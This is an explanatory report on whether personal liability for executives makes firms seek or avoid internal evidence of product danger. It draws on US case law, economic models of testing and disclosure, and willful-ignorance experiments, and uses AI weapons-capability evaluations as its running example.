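# Does personal executive liability encourage or suppress internal evidence of danger?

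## Personal liability and how a firm comes to hold evidence of danger

Personal executive liability is a legal penalty imposed on a named officer of a company, not only on the company itself. It can be a fine, a ban from holding office or a prison term. Legislators turn to it when they doubt that corporate fines change much, since shareholders bear those fines and the managers who made the decision may lose nothing. To prevent harm, a firm needs internal evidence of danger, meaning the test results, incident records, research and warnings it holds that show its product could cause serious harm. Prosecutors and plaintiffs can later use this evidence against the executive who received it. The threat of a personal penalty might therefore lead executives to look harder for danger, or to make sure the firm holds less evidence of it.

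A decision by the AI company Anthropic in May 2025 shows where that pressure would fall. Before releasing its model Claude Opus 4, the company ran dangerous-capability evaluations to test whether the model could significantly help people with a basic science background make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model clearly outperformed its predecessor on some weapons-related tasks, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. These results did not prove that the model had crossed the company's threshold, but Anthropic could not rule it out. It released the model with stronger safeguards, which it could relax later, and kept testing.

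Somebody had to decide whether to test further, whom to tell and what to write. The wording alone is delicate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company did not claim to know the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out." That describes an uncertain result candidly, but a plaintiff's lawyer could quote it to a jury as evidence against the company.

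Anthropic made these choices under its own policy, which Anthropic (2023) has revised many times. Under that policy, staff have a channel for reporting breaches, and a trust outside management can request external review of the company's risk reports. With personal liability, the officer who receives the test results could go to prison if the model later helped somebody build a weapon. Critics fear that this threat would lead firms to test less, move tests under lawyers so that the results are privileged, and record findings less candidly. Supporters expect an executive facing this threat to demand early warning, pay for more tests and want the answers in writing, because a file showing that she asked and then acted is her best defense. The same executive may react in both ways, insisting on hearing bad news but only by telephone, so that there is no written record.

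### Forms of personal liability

Officer certification is a signed statement by a named officer that a report is accurate or a control works, with personal penalties if it is false. The best-known example is the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, under which chief executives and finance chiefs vouch for their companies' financial reports. The penalty is for the false statement, so it can apply even when no harm follows. An officer who has to sign has a reason to question the people below her, and perhaps to make them sign too. But if the penalty depends on knowing that the statement was false, an officer who has heard nothing bad can sign with little fear of being punished.

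The responsible corporate officer doctrine is harsher. Under this US rule, an officer with authority to prevent or correct a violation can be guilty of it even if she neither took part in it nor knew about it. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in two food and drug cases, *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975). It comes close to strict liability, which holds a person liable for a harm or violation whether or not she knew or was careless, but an officer may still argue that she was powerless to prevent the violation. In principle, then, ignorance doesn't protect her. Whether the doctrine encourages her to look for violations depends on whether she can fix them before a regulator finds them.

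Many other crimes and civil wrongs, including fraud, involve knowledge-based liability, which requires that the person knew of the danger or deliberately avoided knowing. An evaluation report can supply proof of knowledge that a prosecutor would otherwise struggle to find. Negligence does not require knowledge, so a careless officer can be liable for dangers she should have known about. The corporate-law scholar Martin Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, observes that an AI system may cause harm without any person or company having the required knowledge or intent. He thinks such gaps in liability are probably rare. But a firm could widen them by choosing not to test.

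The last form is a duty of oversight, which Delaware law places on the directors of companies incorporated there. These include roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to the corporate lawyer Patrick Meson. Under the 1996 *Caremark* decision, directors can be liable if in bad faith they fail to set up any system to keep them informed, or if they consciously disregard the warnings it produces. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about an ice cream maker whose listeria outbreak killed three people, the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed because the board had no process of its own for overseeing food safety. The stockholders did not need to show that the board had ignored a specific warning.

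In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers also owe this duty, within their areas of responsibility. Stockholders had accused the company's head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of committing harassment himself. The court reasoned that officers see the business every day, while directors meet only a few times a year, so officers must make a good-faith effort to build information systems and must either deal with red flags or report them upward. The court drew on an earlier federal case, *Tower Air*, in which officers had allegedly done nothing after an airline's safety director told them about maintenance problems. The appeals court in that case wrote that "lives are on the line" and found no explanation for such passivity except bad faith.

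Of the four forms, only the oversight duty directly obliges an executive to arrange for bad news to reach her. The duty is weak because liability requires bad faith, a higher bar than even gross negligence. An officer who tried honestly but built a poor system should not be liable. The claims against directors in the McDonald's case were dismissed on similar grounds, and Paul, Weiss concludes in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* that a good-faith effort to respond to reports is enough. The claim against Fairhurst was also dismissed, five weeks after the January ruling against him, because the stockholders had not first asked the board to sue and could not show that asking would have been futile (Delaware Court of Chancery, *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*, 2023). The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) thought this outcome raised questions about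 how much weight the January opinion carries as precedent. Petrin, in *Corporate Accountability for AI*, finds almost no judicial guidance on what the duty requires for AI.

### Indemnity and insurance

Even a successful claim may cost the officer little. A company that indemnifies its officers covers their legal costs and often their settlements and judgments. Delaware's corporation statute allows this if the officer acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was acting in the company's interests, or at least not against them. In a criminal case, she must also have had no reasonable cause to think her conduct was unlawful. When stockholders sue on the company's behalf, as they did at McDonald's, the company may pay for the defense but not the judgment, because it would be paying itself.

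Directors' and officers' insurance fills much of that gap. The same statute lets a company buy cover for losses that it could not itself indemnify. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but the exclusion commonly applies only after a court has made a final finding, and most civil cases settle first. Many Delaware charters also include clauses that free directors from damages for carelessness. Meson explains that these clauses do not cover oversight claims, because Delaware treats a bad-faith failure of oversight as a breach of loyalty.

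Executives still face prison and bans from office themselves, because these penalties can't be passed to an insurer. They also still face fines that the law forbids a company to reimburse, such as those under the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a bribery statute. Other personal liability may work much like liability of the firm, with shareholders and insurers paying. A study finding that executives hardly reacted to a personal penalty is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether they expected to pay it. Indemnity can also depend on the written record. An officer can lose the company's protection if a memo shows that she brushed off a warning, and evidence that she responded helps her keep it.

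### Discovery and legal privilege

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit when each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Regulators and prosecutors have similar powers through subpoenas. A judge can therefore read an engineer's message about a frightening test score years after it was sent. The main exception is legal privilege, which keeps confidential communications with lawyers and material prepared for litigation from opponents and courts.

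The leading case on attorney-client privilege inside companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976 accountants told Upjohn, a drug maker, that a foreign subsidiary had made payments to government officials. The general counsel sent questionnaires to managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers interviewed dozens of employees. Upjohn voluntarily reported the questionable payments but refused the tax authorities' demand for the questionnaires and interview notes. An appeals court had ruled that the privilege covered only the senior people who direct the company's response to legal advice. It feared that broader protection would encourage top management to ignore unpleasant facts and create a "zone of silence." The Supreme Court disagreed and extended the protection to what lower-level employees had told the lawyers, because those employees often have the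 facts a lawyer needs.

The Court and the government disagreed about a version of this report's question. The government argued that the risk of civil or criminal liability was enough to make companies consult lawyers, even without a broad privilege. The Court replied in a footnote that the depth and quality of internal investigations would suffer without one. It gave no data to support this prediction, and it was mostly considering the company's liability rather than executives'.

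The privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts. A witness need not reveal what she told the lawyer, but she cannot withhold a fact merely because she told it to the lawyer. The tax authorities remained free to question Upjohn's employees and had already interviewed about 25 of them. Litigants sometimes read too much into this limit, which lets an opponent ask about the facts but does not give access to the lawyer's file. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who cited the Court's line about facts in an attempt to get an investigating lawyer's notes.

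The work-product doctrine separately protects papers prepared for litigation. An opponent can sometimes overcome it by showing a substantial need for the papers and no other reasonable way to get the equivalent, but notes that reveal a lawyer's thinking are far harder to obtain. The Supreme Court originally justified the protection, in a 1947 case that *Upjohn* quotes, by the fear that lawyers would otherwise keep less candid records. Without it, the Court wrote, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten."

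Suppose an AI company's general counsel commissions the weapons evaluation. An opponent in litigation can ask the engineer under oath what the model did in the test, because privilege does not protect facts. The engineer's memo to the general counsel, written so that the company can get legal advice, is probably privileged. Logs that the laboratory would have kept anyway probably are not, because sending an ordinary business record to a lawyer does not make it privileged. When tests serve both safety and legal advice, there is much room to dispute what is privileged. Even unprivileged facts may be hard to recover in practice, because an opponent has to know that there was a test, the engineer has to remember it, and the company may no longer have that version of the model.

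The privilege also belongs to the company, not the executive. If the company decides to cooperate with prosecutors, it can waive the privilege and hand over the memo that she hoped would stay secret. Having lawyers direct the tests therefore protects the firm better than it protects the executive.

### Willful blindness

Strategic ignorance means choosing not to learn a fact to avoid the consequences of knowing it. Under the long-standing legal rule of willful blindness, courts treat deliberately avoiding a fact as knowing it. The leading modern case is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2011. A company called Pentalpha had copied all but the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by its competitor SEB, working from an overseas model that would not normally carry US patent markings. Its chief executive, John Sham, then asked a lawyer whether the company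 could sell its fryer, without mentioning that it was a copy. The Court could see no motive for withholding that fact except to manufacture deniability.

The Court required that a person both subjectively believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. This standard is harder to meet than recklessness, where someone knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, or negligence, where someone should have known of the risk but did not. The case was a civil patent suit, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) pointed out that the test could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. It may also apply to officers who sign certifications, because the Court cited its own 1899 ruling that a bank officer certifies a bad check willfully if he purposely keeps himself ignorant of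 whether the customer has the money.

Under this rule, stopping a test late is more dangerous for an AI executive than never starting one. A research chief who sees alarming early scores and cancels the follow-up so that nobody can confirm them seems to meet both requirements. An executive who never paid for a weapons evaluation, and had no particular reason to expect a bad result, meets neither. It is harder to judge an executive who strongly suspects a problem but doesn't look into it. The phrase "deliberate actions" helps her, and the Court faulted the lower court for not requiring active efforts to avoid knowledge. Yet one of the appeals court rulings that the Court cited with approval treats an intentional failure to investigate clear warning signs as enough. Either way, the rule gives executives a reason not to start testing, even though it is meant to punish ignorance.

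### Four questions to ask of any rule

Rules that all go by the name of "executive liability" can differ enough to produce opposite behavior. Four questions separate them.

1. Who pays?
2. Does knowledge matter?
3. Is testing compulsory?
4. Who can later read the record?

The question of who pays covers both who is formally held liable and who bears the cost after indemnity and insurance. Asking it also helps avoid the common mistake of applying evidence about company liability directly to personal liability. Much of the evidence on how firms treat damaging information comes from fines and damages imposed on companies, and an executive who risks prison may behave quite differently from one who risks poor quarterly results.

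If liability depends on what an executive knew, not knowing can protect her, and the doctrine of willful blindness removes only part of that protection. If liability doesn't depend on knowledge, ignorance is no defense, but she may still be reluctant to create a document that would make the case against her easier to prove or her sentence worse.

If a law requires a particular test, skipping it is a violation that a regulator can detect without knowing what the test would have found. A firm that wants to avoid evidence of danger may then be tempted to test less rigorously, soften the wording of the result, or have a lawyer control how the result is reported. None of the four forms of liability requires a specific test on its own.

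A report that only a safety regulator can see carries different risks from one that every future plaintiff can obtain. Some records are also outside the firm's control from the start. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity group, spent a week testing unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the company's biological content filters switched off. One version outscored every human expert who had taken the group's virology test. SecureBio published its own account, including its judgment that the model's potential to help expert actors plan remained a critical concern. Once an outside tester has written down such a judgment, the company's executives can no longer decide how candid that record will be.

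## What economic models predict about testing under liability

Economists have mostly modeled the firm as a single decision maker. The firm can pay to find out whether its product is dangerous, and the law determines the consequences of knowing. The models rarely include executives, so their results apply to a named officer only if she faces similar consequences. They still show which assumptions determine whether a rule encourages or discourages testing.

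### When the law requires firms to disclose results

In one of the earliest models, a seller can, paradoxically, safely avoid testing only if the law requires sellers to disclose whatever they know. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, considered a seller who can test quality for free. If the law lets the seller keep the result private, buyers who know that testing is free assume that a silent seller tested and got a bad result. A seller who hasn't tested cannot prove it, and may as well test and publish. If disclosure is mandatory, buyers take a law-abiding seller's silence to mean that there was no test, and they assume average quality.

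Testing usually costs money, though, and that changes what buyers can infer from silence. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a market in which each firm knows what a test would cost it, but buyers don't. Buyers therefore can't tell whether a silent firm got a bad result or found the test too expensive. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that tests can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. If it doesn't test, buyers suspect it of withholding a bad result and pay less. A duty to disclose removes both reasons to test, so fewer firms do.

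Mandatory disclosure may still be worth having, since buyers can avoid products they know to be dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell prove that society can be better off either with it or without it, and say they found no simple condition for telling which. They expect firms to test too little under mandatory disclosure, because buyers keep part of the benefit of testing. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test is worth half as much to the firm as to society.

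Liability for harm changes the result only if it is strict. Under a negligence rule, firms take the required care and owe nothing, so a duty to disclose still discourages testing. Under strict liability, buyers expect full compensation and don't care about the risk, so disclosure rules make no difference. The firm still has some reason to test, because knowing its future liability helps it set the right price.

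This reason to test is narrow because the firms in this model choose their level of care before they see the result, so a test can change the price and the number of buyers but cannot make the product safer. Anthropic's weapons evaluation in 2025 mattered because the company could add safeguards afterward. A model without that option leaves out the main benefit of testing and probably understates how much a liable firm would want to know the results.

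Polinsky and Shavell also point out that the trade-off would disappear if regulators could perfectly control how much firms test, because regulators could then require both the tests and the disclosure. Actual testing rules have gaps. US rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last.

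Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favorable to mandatory disclosure, which he recommends for sellers. Sellers who can hide bad news have too much reason to investigate, since they may pay for information just to find something good to advertise, even if it only reveals a product's value earlier and doesn't help anyone increase it. But *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure is no longer ideal if sellers know more than buyers before they investigate, and that voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. An executive deciding whether to order a test is usually in that position, because she already has suspicions about her own product.

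Tougher enforcement can reduce testing or even disclosure. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, consider a regulator that can detect and fine a firm for concealing what it found. In their model, stricter enforcement makes firms report less selectively but also search less. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, finds that a seller may disclose less often when the damages for withholding rise. Buyers in his model can collect those damages, so they pay more for an asset when its seller stays silent.

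### When a firm's own monitoring helps to convict it

Disclosure rules matter in these models because bad news drives away customers, but bad news can also lead to prosecution. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) models a firm whose efforts to catch lawbreaking employees also make its own punishment more likely. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) develops the idea with the example of a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls. Recording deters some fraud, which reduces the firm's expected fines, but it also makes the government more likely to discover the fraud that still occurs, which raises them. Arlen and Kraakman call this second effect the liability enhancement effect.

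In one numerical example, five employees break the law if the firm does not monitor, and the government catches each with probability 1/5, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If the firm monitors, three employees break the law, but the government catches each with probability 1/2, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The firm therefore will not monitor, and a larger fine increases the difference in expected cost.

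Prosecutors use such records. The government examined the trading firm Princeton Newport's records to identify an employee who might have traded illegally, and later gathered evidence against the firm from its documents and taped calls.

Strict liability works better for precautions that don't affect detection, such as tighter warehouse security, than for testing. The firm pays for whatever goes wrong, so it buys the precautions that are worth their cost. Testing for danger is harder to encourage because it both prevents harm and creates evidence.

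Arlen and Kraakman would therefore tie the penalty to whether the firm monitored. If a firm that monitored properly owed nothing for the remaining wrongdoing, discovering it would no longer cost the firm anything, but the firm's prices would not reflect the harm that wrongdoing causes. They therefore prefer a high penalty that falls substantially, though not to zero, for firms that monitor, investigate and report. Courts would have to know what counts as proper monitoring, which is difficult when it depends on human effort rather than equipment. They argue that even a poorly specified duty would produce some monitoring in cases where strict liability might produce none.

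Unlike fraud, a product's danger may be unknown to the firm itself. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) studied firms in this position in *Environmental Self-Auditing*. They cite Coors, which discovered during a costly review of its Colorado brewery that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about without the review.

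In one model, a firm pays to investigate and then decides whether to fix what it finds. The regulator is more likely to catch a firm that has investigated. To give such a firm the right incentive to fix problems, the regulator sets the fine so that the firm expects to pay an amount equal to the harm it causes. A firm that hasn't investigated faces the same fine but is less likely to be caught, so it expects to pay less than the harm. Investigation therefore saves the firm less than it saves society. It also makes the firm more likely to be fined for harms that would cost too much to fix. A negligence rule removes that added risk, but the firm still gains too little from investigating.

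To avoid discouraging investigation, a regulator can fine uninvestigated violations more heavily, so that a firm expects to pay for the full harm whether or not it investigated. Regulators often can't tell whether a firm investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest basing the fine on how the violation came to light. In their example, the regulator catches 30 percent of violations at firms that investigated and 15 percent at firms that did not. It finds a revealing document in 70 percent of the cases it catches in the first group and 20 percent in the second. If the fine is four-thirds of the harm when there is a document and eight times the harm when there is none, both kinds of firm expect to pay exactly the harm. (The article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but its totals only work with four-thirds.) Under knowledge-based liability, by contrast, a revealing document increases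 the penalty.

They also propose lower fines for firms that report their own violations, and higher fines for a harm that the firm would have fixed if it had looked. But a firm may report a minor violation to distract the regulator from a serious one, and to set the higher fines, the regulator has to know which harms were cheap enough to fix. Simply forgiving firms that audit themselves is also risky, since Guerrero and Innes found that sweeping immunity laws in US states raised toxic pollution while limited protections reduced it.

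### An officer's decision in numbers

The same reasoning applies to an officer who must decide whether to test a product before release. Suppose she personally bears all the costs, which are in the same units. The product is dangerous with probability 0.1, and releasing a dangerous product causes harm with probability 0.2. If harm occurs, her penalty is 50. A test costs 0.1 and is always right. A fix costs 3 and removes the danger.

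If she tests and finds the danger, she will fix it, because fixing it costs her 3, while releasing the product anyway has an expected cost of 0.2 × 50 = 10. Testing therefore has an expected cost of 0.1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.4, and she will test only if not testing has a higher expected cost.

| Rule | Expected cost of not testing | Does she test? |
|---|---:|---|
| Knowledge-based liability | 0 | No |
| Strict liability | 1.0 | Yes |
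| Strict liability, with the penalty cut to 20 if she did not know | 0.4 | Indifferent |
| Strict liability, with untested harm traced to the firm 30% of the time | 0.3 | No |
| Knowledge-based liability, plus a fine of 1 for a missing test, discovered half the time | 0.5 | Yes |

The figure of 1.0 under strict liability is *dhP*, where *d* = 0.1 is the chance that an untested product is dangerous, *h* = 0.2 is the chance that a dangerous release causes harm, and *P* = 50 is the penalty. If the test costs *t* and the fix costs *c*, the executive tests under strict liability when *t* < *d*(*hP* − *c*). Here the right-hand side is 0.7 and the test costs 0.1, so she tests.

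Under knowledge-based liability, a larger penalty gives an officer no more reason to test, because she pays nothing if she doesn't test, whether the penalty is 50 or 500. A stronger suspicion of danger gives her more reason not to test. If she thinks the chance of danger is 0.5 instead of 0.1, her expected cost of testing rises to 1.6, because she is more likely to have to pay for a fix, while not testing still costs her nothing.

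Strict liability reverses this, but it can fail too. A judge may cut the penalty to 20 for an officer who didn't know of the danger, which is enough to make the officer indifferent between testing and not testing. Investigators may also never trace the harm to a product that nobody tested. If the chance of tracing is 30 percent, the officer is better off not testing. Pfaff and Sanchirico identified the same problem for firms.

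A fine for the missing test can be small because it applies even when no harm occurs. If the regulator discovers a missing test half the time, any fine above 0.8 makes testing worthwhile for the executive, while the penalty for harm is 50. The fine has to be larger when the executive has more reason to suspect danger, and at a 0.5 chance of danger it must exceed 3.2. The regulator must also define the test precisely enough that an uninformative test doesn't count.

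### How an officer differs from a firm

Polinsky and Shavell (1993) explain in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* why penalties on the firm may not be enough. A firm can fire an employee or withhold his pay, but it may not be able to make him lose as much as the harm he could cause. In their example, an accident costs $500,000 and happens 4 percent of the time if an employee is careless and 1 percent if he is careful. Being careful costs him $2,000. If the most the firm can do is withhold his wages, he expects to keep about $31,000 if he is careless and $30,000, after the cost of care, if he is careful, so he chooses to be careless.

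A government fine of $100,000 on the employee changes his choice. The firm must raise his wage to compensate for the risk, but carelessness would now leave him with only $28,000. If the government reduces the firm's liability by the amount of the employee's fine, the firm's cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $37,000, so the firm gains from having its employees exposed to punishment. This is a strong argument for personal penalties, but care in this model produces no evidence against anyone, so we can't use the model to predict whether an officer would look for danger.

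Limited wealth weakens a fine in the testing example as well. If the officer owns only 10, strict liability can take no more than that, and not testing costs her an expected 0.2. She wouldn't fix a danger even if she found one, because the expected fine for leaving it unfixed is 2, which is less than the cost of the fix. Prison can get around this limit. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) describe it as an alternative when a person's assets are too small for fines to work, but a second-best one because prisons are expensive and society loses the prisoner's work.

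Risk aversion can make an officer more or less willing to test for danger, depending on the liability rule. Suppose a fix removes only 90 percent of the danger. Under strict liability, testing and fixing reduce her chance of punishment from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, so fear of prison makes her more willing to test. Under knowledge-based liability, the same fear makes her avoid the test, because testing and fixing raise her chance of punishment from zero to 0.2 percent by leaving her aware of a danger she has not fully removed.

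The firm, rather than the officer, usually pays for tests and fixes, which supports the claim that an officer facing prison will demand more of both. She may even demand too much. Polinsky and Shavell warn that people who fear a mistaken conviction may take excessive care or abandon worthwhile activities. But she can lose a bonus or a promotion if a launch is delayed. In the example, if finding a danger would cost her more than 9, she won't test even under strict liability. She would still fix a known danger if fixing it cost her less than 10.

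Short tenure reduces the threat further. Arlen and Kraakman note that a manager may have retired or joined another company before anyone detects the wrongdoing. She can still be held liable, but proving her part in an old decision may be difficult. A launch delay, by contrast, hurts her immediately. If there is a 60 percent chance that the harm comes to light too late to punish her, the expected penalty for not testing falls to 0.4 and she is indifferent again.

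Polinsky and Shavell recommend strict liability for the firm and negligence for its employees. An employee who takes proper care is not liable, so he has a strong reason to meet the standard, and the threat of prison can deter carelessness without anyone being imprisoned. This rule encourages the testing officer to test only if a court treats releasing an untested product as careless. If the court considers only whether she responded properly to what she knew, she has the same reason to avoid the test as under knowledge-based liability.

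### What the models leave out

The officer in the example cares only about the consequences for herself. If she minded causing harm as much as she would mind a penalty of more than 20, she would test even under knowledge-based liability. This threshold is less than half the legal penalty of 50, so a fairly ordinary conscience could outweigh the incentive to stay ignorant. But her conscience might also lead her to avoid the test, as some people in laboratory experiments avoid learning whether their choices hurt others. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, argue that the law deters people partly by expressing social condemnation, and that corporate liability is vital to expressing it. A model that includes only fines and prison terms would leave out that effect.

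The doctrine of willful blindness can give an officer a reason to test under knowledge-based liability, because a court might treat her failure to test as knowledge if harm occurs. She tests if she thinks the chance of such a ruling, given harm, is above 40 percent. That threshold falls to 32 percent when her suspicion of danger is 0.5. The doctrine therefore has the most effect on officers who already suspect something. However, it requires deliberate action, so the chance is unlikely to reach either threshold for an officer who simply never ordered a test.

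Employees can also reveal what an officer would prefer to hide. Arlen and Kraakman list several ways to get this information, including subpoenas, cash rewards for informants and laws that make managers personally liable for failing to report a danger. If test results are likely to leak, it becomes riskier for an officer to know about a danger and ignore it. But employees can reveal that the officer refused to pay for a test. If such reports raise the chance of discovering a missing test from 50 to 90 percent, the fine needed to make the officer test falls from 0.8 to about 0.44.

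Perhaps the models' most serious omission is that an officer can order a test and still keep the result vague or out of the files. The models assume that a firm has either tested or not, and that any result it discloses is accurate. Herresthal does show that hidden testing with optional disclosure can benefit both parties when one tests, the other makes the safety decision, and they disagree enough about how much risk is acceptable. But in her model, any result the tester discloses is verifiable. If officers can influence how results are worded, a rule that gets them to test may still leave the firm with a poor record of what the tests found.

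## Laboratory experiments on avoiding knowledge and on being held accountable

In laboratory experiments, many people who would behave well if they knew the facts choose not to learn them. Similarly, an officer with an ordinary conscience might not order a test where the law rewards her for staying ignorant, even if she would act on a bad result.

### Declining free information about harm

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, paired participants anonymously and let one member of each pair choose between two payments. Option A paid the chooser $6 and option B paid her $5. In the first condition, she could see that A paid the other person $1 and B paid him $5. In this condition, 74 percent of choosers picked B, giving up $1 while the other person gained $4.

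In the second condition, the experimenters hid the other person's payments. These were equally likely to be the same as before or reversed, in which case A was better for both people. The chooser could find out for free by clicking a button. According to Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, 44 percent never clicked. When the two people's interests conflicted, 37 percent chose B, half the share in the first condition.

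Among choosers whose interests conflicted with the other person's, 75 percent of those who clicked to see the payments chose B, almost the same share as when everyone could see them. None of those who didn't click chose B. The information seems to have still influenced the people who looked at it, although they may have been more generous to begin with.

Some participants may stay ignorant because clicking takes a little effort or because they prefer to do nothing. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed both explanations by making participants open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the payments. They also arranged the payments so that the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53 percent chose the folder that kept them ignorant. When interests conflicted, 22 percent made the fair choice, compared with 78 percent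 when the payments were visible. The study was small, with 54 students, half of whom only received money.

Later experiments mostly confirm the effect but suggest it is smaller. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants and found that 40 percent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everyone had it. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by two of the same researchers, reports this as a fall from 55 to 39 percent. The original experiment found a fall of 37 points.

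The share of participants who stay ignorant also varies greatly with the setting, from 16 to 73 percent in the 14 studies for which Grossman and Hua had figures. More participants looked when looking cost less or when being fair would cost them less. Fewer looked under time pressure, which matters for a company hurrying to release a product. Fewer also looked when the selfish option was unlikely to hurt anyone. In the economic model of an officer liable only for what she knows, a stronger suspicion of danger gave her more reason to avoid the test, but in these experiments a greater chance of harm seems to make people more willing to look. An officer who suspects serious danger may therefore feel obliged by conscience to run the test even though avoiding it is in her legal interest.

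The default also affects how often people avoid information. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, far fewer participants remained ignorant when they had to say whether they wanted the information, and fewer still when they would see it unless they declined. A law could similarly require an evaluation unless a named officer refused it in writing. However, about half of the participants in Larson and Capra's folder experiment actively chose ignorance, which is a reason for caution about this approach.

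Some experiments find no effect. Grossman and Hua list null results from Norwegian samples, donation decisions and games that involve trust. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* adds a null result for bribery. The paper points out that in some settings people may have less need of an excuse because they don't regard taking the largest bribe as a serious wrong. An executive who thinks releasing an untested product is normal in her industry may not need one either.

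### Why people decline to look

The usual explanation is that ignorance lets people be selfish without feeling or looking selfish. Scientific American reports some support for this from the pooled data. People who asked for the information were seven percentage points more likely to choose altruistically than people who were given it, which suggests that generous people seek information out and that some of the others deliberately avoid it.

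Excuse-seeking probably accounts for only a minority of the ignorance, though. In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) had some participants make the same choice on behalf of two strangers. These participants gained nothing from either option, so they had no selfishness to excuse, but many still didn't look. Exley and Kessler compared this version with the usual one, in studies with 4,626 participants in total, and concluded that concern for one's image explains at most 19 to 34 percent of the avoidance. The rest could come from laziness, inattention, confusion, a dislike of trading one person's interests against another's, or a wish not to hear bad news.

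In a newer experiment, reported in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) gave the same 878 people, recruited online, several kinds of decision. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, 23 percent stayed ignorant of what the charity would get. When they divided money between two charities, 20 percent stayed ignorant. Thirteen percent did not look even when the hidden figure would have shown which option gave a charity more, at no cost to anyone.

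Only about 21 percent of the ignorance in the first kind of decision fit the excuse-seeking pattern, in which a person avoided information only when her own money was at stake and chose generously when she had to see the consequences. A third came from people who ignored the information in every setting, which looks like inattention, and another 19 percent came from people who ignored it whenever there was a trade-off. These figures are approximate because Pesch and colleagues inferred motives from patterns of choice, and because the participants who dropped out tended to be less generous and less conscientious than those who stayed.

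The motive matters because different legal rules address different kinds of ignorance. If an executive hasn't tested a product because nobody raised the question, a heavier penalty for knowingly releasing a dangerous one will do little. A required test or a duty to set up a reporting system would do more. The willful blindness doctrine targets people who deliberately avoid knowledge, but it might not reach even them in a case like the laboratory game. The Supreme Court's test requires a belief that the fact is highly probable and deliberate action to avoid learning it. Players who avoided the information knew only that there was an even chance of harm, and they avoided it simply by not pressing a button.

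### Ignorance, delegation and blame

People asked to punish others partly accept ignorance as an excuse. In Bartling, Engl and Weber's *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?* (2013), a third party could punish the chooser after seeing the decision and the resulting payments. When the outcome was unfair, third parties punished choosers less if they had stayed ignorant than if they had looked and gone ahead anyway. When the outcome was not unfair, they punished the ignorant choosers more than the informed ones.

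The participants in effect punished harm less when it was done in ignorance, but added a separate penalty for not looking. Only the penalty for not looking encourages testing. If judges and juries have similar instincts, an officer may expect some leniency for ignorance even under strict liability, where ignorance is not supposed to matter.

Another way to avoid responsibility is to have somebody else decide. In three experiments, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), *Self-Interest through Delegation*, had people repeatedly either choose how much money to share with a recipient or hire an agent to choose for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, in many cases close to nothing. The person who hires the agent can feel less responsible for the result, and the agent can feel that he is only carrying out orders.

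In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether people delegate to escape punishment. The game had four players and 20 points to divide. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or keep 9, give 9 to the second player and leave 1 for each of the last two. He could also pass the decision to the second player, who could not refuse it. In some sessions, one of the last two players could then spend a point to deduct up to 7 points from the others.

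The first player delegated the decision to the second player about three times as often when the receivers could punish. When the second player then made the unfair choice, the receivers mainly punished him and hardly punished the first player. Enough second players chose unfairly to make delegation the most profitable option. When the game ran for ten rounds, the receivers did not learn to blame the first player more, and delegation became more common.

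Passing the decision to a die shifted some of the blame, but less than passing it to a person did. Oexl and Grossman (2013), *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, tested a variant in which the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. The selfish first player still received less punishment than if he had chosen directly.

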